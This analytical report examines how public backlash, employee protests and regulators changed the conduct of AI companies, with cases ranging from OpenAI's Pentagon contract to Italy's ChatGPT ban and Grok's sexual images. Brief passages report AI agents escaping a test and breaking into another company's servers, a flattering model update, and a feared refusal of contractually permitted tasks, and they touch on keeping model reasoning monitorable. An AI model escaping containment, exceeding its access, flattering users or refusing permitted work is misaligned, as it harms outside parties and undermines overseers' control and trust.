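OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the condition that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. It ruled out using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control, and for "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Both limits mostly restated existing rules.

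OpenAI argued that its arrangement was safer than Anthropic's because it did not rely on the contract alone. The models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could operate its own filters, and staff with security clearance would be involved. This is a serious argument because Anthropic had no way to enforce its limits. But outsiders cannot inspect a classified system, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well the filters work. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though as Anthropic's chief executive he was not a neutral judge.

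On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new wording that barred the department from "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

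The public criticism very likely caused the amendment, since OpenAI faced no legal action over the contract and the government had no reason of its own to reopen an agreement it had just signed. Critics within OpenAI may have mattered as much as customers, since employees at OpenAI and Google had publicly sided with Anthropic.

It is harder to judge how much the amendment achieved. The clause on purchased data fills a gap, because US agencies can buy information that they would need a warrant to collect. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the department describes as incidental, and the new text begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer could read as a limit on the promise. The amendment did not change the clause on weapons. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised more questions about how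 far the company would go for the government. OpenAI kept the contract, so the boycott failed in its larger aim.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond first, and misapplied a law about sabotage to a contract dispute. Officials had justified the designation with one four-page memo. The day after the department finalised the designation, the memo's author wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

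According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had raised no concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness until the negotiations became public. In the memo, the department complained that the company was using the talks for public relations and had become hostile "through the press". If Judge Lin is right, the publicity that won Anthropic its new customers also provoked the government.

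The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and concerned a separate law on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at a hearing in May doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

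Two of the three judges ruled for the government on 25 September, and the third dissented. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin had relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter Claude once the military had installed it, but the fear the majority described was about what the company might do earlier, in training.

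After these rulings the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. The wider measures that Judge Lin struck down, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, remained blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

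In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic had suffered little because its valuation had risen. Judge Lin replied that it had risen because she had suspended the measures. Her point is fair, and it affects what the episode can show about reputation. For a few weeks, customers rewarded Anthropic while nobody knew whether its business clients would be allowed to stay. Her order then removed most of that danger. Without the order, the company might have had to give up either its two limits or a large part of its revenue.

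Trade associations told the court that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's. A lab deciding whether to refuse a government request now has to weigh a burst of new subscribers against the chance of a ban. A lab with more government business or less money than Anthropic might well comply.

### Visible faults and cheap reversals

The table measures speed from the first major story or announcement to the first concrete change, leaving out apologies.

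| What people objected to | Speed | Depth | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 6 days | Contracts with staff | Lasting, and hard to undo |
| The flattering update | 2 to 4 days | The model, then release tests | The flattery measure lasted; other promises are hard to check |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Within a week | Product restored, with no gain in safety | About six months |
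| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | No change | None | None |
| Google's missing model card | 22 days | Disclosure only | Gemini 3 Pro's card came at launch, with new laws on the way |
| Google's record on safety reports (lawmakers' letter) | No visible change | None clearly due to the letter | None |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | 3 days | Wording on surveillance; the deal stayed | Unclear, since the work is classified |

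Backlash may work best when users can see the fault and the company can easily reverse it. OpenAI's flattering update fits this hypothesis, because anyone could see the problem in a screenshot and the company still had the previous version. The first removal of GPT-4o also fits.

A company's response to backlash seems to depend more on whether it needs the people who object than on how visible the issue is to users. No user could see OpenAI's exit agreements, but employees saw them as a threat to their own savings, and OpenAI could not easily replace those employees. It dropped the agreements within a week. GPT-4o's retirement was obvious to everyone who used the model, but protest achieved nothing, and OpenAI could do without the model's last users.

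How much a company stood to lose is a better explanation. Whenever a company gave way, it gave up something fairly minor: a clause it said it had never enforced, a version three days old, a six-page document, a few sentences in a contract. But this reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever a company gave up must have been minor. For example, the Pentagon contract, at up to $200 million, was small for OpenAI, so by that measure cancelling it would have been a minor loss too. But cancelling could have hurt OpenAI far more than that, given how Anthropic had just been treated for saying no.

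Seven objections, five of them to the same company, are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and a different selection might lead to a different conclusion. The Grok image scandal, for example, involved a fault that anyone could see, but regulators intervened so early that it is a poor test of public pressure alone.

If labs' responses to backlash depend mostly on cost, backlash will have the least effect on the most expensive safety measures. Public criticism did not make a lab delay a major model or pay for a long programme of tests in any of these episodes. OpenAI's promise to block releases of models that behave badly comes closest, and keeping it could become expensive the first time testers object to a model when a competitor is about to release a better one.

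## Cases of employee protest

A few hundred employees can worry an AI company more than a few hundred thousand customers. A customer paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If losing an experienced researcher costs a lab $3 million (an invented figure) in recruitment, higher pay and delay, one resignation costs as much as losing 12,500 subscribers for a year. Few people can do the work, and competitors are keen to hire them. Employees also hear about plans before customers do, while the plans are still easy to change.

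Employees are strongest when they can leave together. Suppose a lab has a contract worth $100 million and loses $3 million for each researcher who resigns over it. If ten resign, the lab loses $30 million and keeps the contract. If 50 credibly threaten to resign, it stands to lose $150 million and should drop the contract. But someone who resigns alone may give up a fortune in shares and change nothing, so each of the 50 needs to know that the others would resign too. An open letter helps by showing how many people agree, although signing is much easier than resigning.

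### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google employees had already been arguing about it internally. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned.

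On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

This took about twelve weeks from the first news story, and no official had threatened legal action. The signatories made up less than 5 percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, and Google could easily have replaced a dozen people. It probably worried more about the AI specialists who might refuse to join or stay. The contract was also small, reportedly worth $9 million or more, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would lead to much larger military sales.

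The protest changed what Google sold and what it promised, but it had less effect on the drone programme. Google kept working on the programme until its contract expired, and the Pentagon continued with other contractors. Employees can withhold only their own labour, so a customer with other suppliers can use them instead.

Google dropped the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The pledge had lasted more than six years, far longer than most of OpenAI's concessions to its users, but nobody outside Google could enforce it.

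Google's staff had lost influence well before then. In 2022 the company won a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had to put the mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of any duty to investors. According to Neuron Makers, the board said that Altman had not been candid with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities."

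By Monday morning, OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed their letter. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* reports that about 95 percent of employees signed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered a job to anyone who left, and Fortune (2023) credits the threat of mass departure with ending the dispute. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday.

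The staff protest at OpenAI was the most powerful at any AI company, and it defeated the people whose job was to oversee safety. The board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but found that it could not use that right. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the board lost three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most valuable work. On this reading, the staff removed a check on the company that no customer or regulator could replace.

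The other reading is that the staff stopped a reckless board from destroying the company. The directors gave them almost no evidence to support the dismissal, and if everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same models without a nonprofit board overseeing them. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than from concerns about product safety.

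Later reporting makes the directors' worries look more serious than they did that weekend. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes about seventy pages of material that Sutskever compiled for fellow directors. In his memos he alleged that Altman had deceived them about internal safety protocols. Most of the letter's signers had not seen this material, so their signatures don't show that they weighed the evidence and rejected it.

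The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. Some investors were considering suing the board, which added to the pressure on it. It is therefore impossible to say how far the 95 percent were motivated by loyalty to Altman, fear for the company or fear for their shares.

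### Resignations and the right to warn

After Altman's return, many of OpenAI's safety researchers left one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Goldman that the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. Jan Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May and complained publicly that safety had come second to products.

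OpenAI broke up that team and, later in May, formed a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead the committee. Altman left it that September. The departures may have pushed OpenAI to create the committee, but the company did not restore the team even after losing nearly half of its AGI safety staff.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to do four things:

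- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not punish employees who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

The last request was a lot to ask of a company, because it would have let employees decide when the official channels had failed. OpenAI avoided it in its reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company agreed that rigorous debate was important and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new safety committee. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, which at least let outsiders see what it had promised its staff. It had already dropped the exit agreements after the press coverage in May.

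Thirteen people, most of whom had already left, could not threaten a mass departure. Their letter probably did more to give lawmakers an argument than to change any lab's rules directly. Former employees tried the legal route again in April 2025, over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. They had no power to stop the conversion, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the former employees joined outside experts in asking both attorneys general to block it. In May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control, and cited its discussions with both offices.

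### Letters about the Pentagon

When the Department of War threatened Anthropic in February 2026, several hundred employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. The letter aimed to stop the department from playing the companies off against one another, and urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to hold to Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

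Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared those limits, then signed the department's contract anyway. Staff and customers both deserve some credit for the tighter wording on surveillance that followed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal on 7 March, but OpenAI kept the contract.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They risked annoying their employers, but they were asking a judge to act, not asking either company to give up a contract.

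Google conceded less to protesting employees than it had in 2018. In late April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. The same week, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

There were fewer signatures this time, but the circumstances had changed more. Google no longer had a pledge for employees to invoke, and military work had become a large business. The government had also just shown what it might do to a lab that refused. Researchers who objected also could not easily find a leading lab without military customers, since even Anthropic wanted to keep its military contract, though on its own terms.

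### OpenAI's president and Leading the Future

The clearest apparent victory for staff in 2026 concerned political donations. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that it has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave the super PAC $25 million in 2025. The super PAC said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

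Some OpenAI employees saw the money as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. They were also unhappy that the company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the group.

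On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed for employees a statement that the company published that day. The company said it had never donated to a super PAC and that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. OpenAI also denied directing Leading the Future or knowing about its operations. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement, and a colleague was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

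Transformer then reported facts that OpenAI had left out. Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who ran the affiliated organisation Build American AI, had written in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later said the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money could have reached him through the super PAC. If so, the denials were accurate, but Leamer saw little difference between the company and its president.

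About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published two days after the Times report, gives an account based on internal Slack messages.

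| | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | OpenAI separated itself from the super PAC on 1 June | It did not mention Lehane's part in setting the group up |
| Brockman's money | The second $25 million had not arrived by the end of June, and he told staff that he had no plans to send it | The group kept the first $25 million, and he did not rule out giving later |
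| OpenAI's lobbying | It dropped the Illinois liability shield and endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill | It went on lobbying over which state laws should become the national model |
| Models and safety tests | No known change | |

The employees deserve some credit for Brockman's decision, since his message was about the effect on them. But the second payment, which the group had expected by the end of March, was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have been having doubts or may have been hearing complaints for months. He also told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and as Yildirim points out, the group was becoming an embarrassment to anyone linked with it.

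Some of the pressure that people credit for Brockman's June message became public only after he sent it, so it cannot explain the message. In July it emerged that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter rules. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that $200,000 of it came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. In September about a hundred Democratic campaign workers wrote their own letter against Leading the Future. The donation news and the letter may still have made it harder for Brockman to change his mind.

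The employees' objections may have affected far more money than they donated. Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, so another $25 million would have increased that total by about a third. The seven employees' donations to the other side amounted to less than 1 percent of $25 million.

OpenAI's change of position on state law could matter more for safety than either sum. Build American AI objected to the Illinois bill's requirement for third-party audits of frontier models, which OpenAI was willing to support. According to Transformer, OpenAI's position shifted in the weeks after employees complained. The company may also have judged that states would pass such laws anyway, and that it was better off helping to choose which law other states copied.

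Brockman gave up a donation but kept his authority. In August he told OpenAI's chief revenue officer that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

### The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, the day after the news about Brockman, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

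Korbak and Wang described different reasons for their firing. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

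Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can check a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces as it works. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had kept his managers informed. He also said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

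OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It said the dismissals of the three researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not say which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and agreed with their recommendations.

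The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Korbak and Balesni don't deny that they communicated closely with outsiders, and Wang doesn't deny that she opened the message. They argue that their jobs allowed the contact and that her mistake was innocent. They also say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while conducting it. An employee could have broken a rule in those conditions without knowing it existed.

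OpenAI had a possible motive to control what METR learned. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent the company a letter citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had restricted the outside auditors to data from a single week. Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact. But companies also have legitimate secrets, and investigating a security breach produces many of them.

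All three had also called for slower AI development or raised safety concerns on X in September. Those statements can't be the whole explanation, because 394 OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement about slowing AI development.

The written policies in force that summer and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material would help to settle the matter. No outside body is known to have reviewed either. Whoever is right, a researcher still at OpenAI can't tell from the company's statements which conversations with an evaluator are safe. A cautious researcher would have fewer of them, and outsiders would then learn less about the company's models.

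### When staff leverage holds

Employees who own shares gain when their company grows quickly, so they may be reluctant to demand anything that would slow it down. In November 2023, the demands of OpenAI's staff also protected the value of their shares. Ending Brockman's donations cost them nothing. Refusing the Pentagon might have brought a ban on OpenAI's products, and far fewer employees pressed the company to refuse.

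*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It did not ask any lab to slow down alone, so the large number of signatures can easily mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), but a company gives up little by endorsing a request addressed to someone else.

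Selling their shares can also make employees more independent, because they can then afford to resign or to give $200,000 to a super PAC. *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026) describes a $7 billion offer in August to buy shares from OpenAI's staff.

A company can fire three people far more easily than 700, and OpenAI had dismissed other employees in disputed circumstances before October 2026. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, mainly, it said, for sharing a document with outside researchers. He says the company told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo about its poor security, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plans for erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which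 she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

These five cases, including the three researchers, don't establish a policy of retaliation, because the press covers dismissals and outsiders don't know how many employees raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. Fearn quotes Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, who took the donations to Guardrails Alliance as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders. A company can also weaken internal critics without firing anyone, by reorganising their teams. OpenAI moved the work of its Preparedness team under other leaders in 2026, though it denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

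A strong job market makes a threat to leave more believable. In January 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab parted with its technology chief, Barret Zoph, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Safety researchers can also move to other AI companies. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, joined Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026).

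Protest inside a company can weaken when employees can easily leave. If the most worried researchers leave one by one, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the company loses the people most likely to organise the next letter. It may even find this convenient if it values their work less than they do. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff was so effective because it covered everyone at once, including the engineers OpenAI needed to keep ChatGPT running.

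The law protects some forms of protest much better than others. California bars employers from punishing workers for their political activity, so the seven donors were fairly well protected. The state also doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But most American employees have no general right to keep their jobs while opposing their employer's products or contracts. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect certain reports to officials and managers about catastrophic risks, but they don't cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR.

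## Cases of government enforcement

Governments, unlike customers, journalists and employees, can make a company stop offering a product. When they have done this to AI companies, changes followed within days or weeks. Fines have taken years, and a court annulled the best-known one, against OpenAI, before the company had paid it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't run without such data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

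The Garante was applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. On 11 April it decided what OpenAI would have to do to get the order lifted. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions, most of them due by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to people before they sign up;
- ask users their age, and keep out those who say they are too young;
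- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest" instead;
- let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the block began. By then OpenAI had published a page telling users and non-users which personal data it used in training, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). It had also created an online form for opting out. OpenAI made the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe.

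The Garante almost certainly caused these changes, since they closely match its list and OpenAI had to make them to reopen. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes further and argues that OpenAI would not have made any of them voluntarily. That is hard to know, because a company growing so fast would soon have needed a proper privacy policy anyway, although the Garante determined when the changes happened.

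The Garante had less success with a condition that fell due after it lifted the block on ChatGPT, which had been its strongest means of pressure. OpenAI was supposed to run a campaign by 15 May on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell Italians how it used their data in training. The Garante later concluded that OpenAI had failed to do so.

### The fine that a court annulled

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, the first for generative AI under the GDPR, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told users too little, had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, and had no system for verifying ages. It also ordered another publicity campaign,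 this time for six months.

On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine and the campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The question was which country's regulator could punish the company. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to the regulator in that country. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had begun formal proceedings.

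Under a 2019 opinion from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, if a company sets up a base while a case is pending, the case moves to the regulator there. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations, and it had already sent Ireland its files on those. The court disagreed and held that any case should move if the first regulator had not reached a final decision, and the Garante had not reached one until November 2024.

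The court cancelled the guarantee OpenAI had put up for the €15 million, so the fine cost the company little beyond legal fees.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take them over. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, doubts that Ireland has any power over violations that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case nobody could punish them. The critique gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no base in the EU that about a dozen European regulators are investigating. It argues that, on the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending case by opening an EU office and getting it recognised a month before the first fine.

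The Rome court's ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to set up in whichever country has the slowest regulator, though courts elsewhere may not follow it. PPC Land (2026) notes that OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, though the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

Ireland's regulator has changed how companies train AI without fining them. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more filtering of personal data. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against the social network X, which was using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed within about a month to stop permanently. Companies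 have nothing to appeal after a settlement like this, but other companies don't get a ruling on what the law requires.

### Grok's sexual images

In late 2025 users of X found that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a research group, examined a sample of images from the week after Christmas and found that 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Most of the people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users also made at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

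This case fits the definition of third-party harm unusually well, because many of the victims had never used Grok and its users were getting the output they had asked for.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026. X first responded on 9 January by limiting the image tool on its site to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change the next day but kept its investigation open.

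The fix came nine days after Ofcom's first contact and two days after the formal investigation began. Press coverage and public disgust were also at their height, and could explain the limit on editing, which applied everywhere. They are a weaker explanation for the second restriction, which applied only where the images were illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have had no reason to leave the tool on elsewhere, so the law probably accounts for that restriction. Neither restriction was fully effective. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people in some of their tests.

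The investigations have moved much more slowly than X did. In October Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could, under certain conditions, see pornography on X. X fixed the fault at once. Ofcom then set aside the parts of its case about protecting children, without deciding whether X had broken the law (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The fix protected children sooner than a contested ruling would have. The rest of the case, about illegal images, was still open in early December, without even a provisional decision.

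The UK's Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, was written for platforms where people share material with one another, and Ofcom (2026) warned in February that the Act has limits when applied to AI chatbots. A chatbot that privately makes the same image for one user may therefore escape rules that would apply if the user posted the image on X.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms such as X to assess and reduce risks like the spread of illegal content, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The investigation was still pending on 3 December. That week a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only needed to enforce its existing ones. If the Commission can't act effectively over sexual images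 of children, it is unlikely to do so over material whose harm people dispute.

California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI, Grok's developer, on 14 January, and two days later sent it a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. X had announced its restrictions before the letter arrived.

### Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. It appeared to be the first suit of its kind by a state against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Families had already brought several suits of their own. Florida wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In April the state had begun a separate criminal investigation into the alleged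 use of ChatGPT in a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting and says it is cooperating.

Florida has no special law on advanced AI models, so it relies mainly on its consumer protection statute, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices, and on public nuisance law. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) therefore devotes many pages to advertising. It quotes OpenAI's assurances to parents and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates, then argues that ChatGPT is unreliable and dangerous. It also criticises advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm or fix a car without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

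If Florida wins with this argument, empty safety claims will become more expensive, which in theory they must be before customers can rely on safety claims. A cautious company might respond by making its products safer, or it might just add a disclaimer.

The complaint also relies on an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman's honesty and on press accounts of Greg Brockman's diary, which had come out in an earlier court case. The New Yorker article first harmed OpenAI's reputation, and within two months it was used in a lawsuit.

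The state's weakest point is the breadth of its claims. It blames ChatGPT for shootings, suicides, addiction in children, public humiliation of professionals and the loss of critical thinking. Proving that ChatGPT caused some of these harms will be much harder than proving that an advertisement was misleading. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so the argument about children is likely to be over whether those controls are good enough.

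Florida's statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state says that ChatGPT has millions of users there. If a court counted one million users as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A court is unlikely to award anything close to that, but the total would depend more on the number of violations than on the amount for each.

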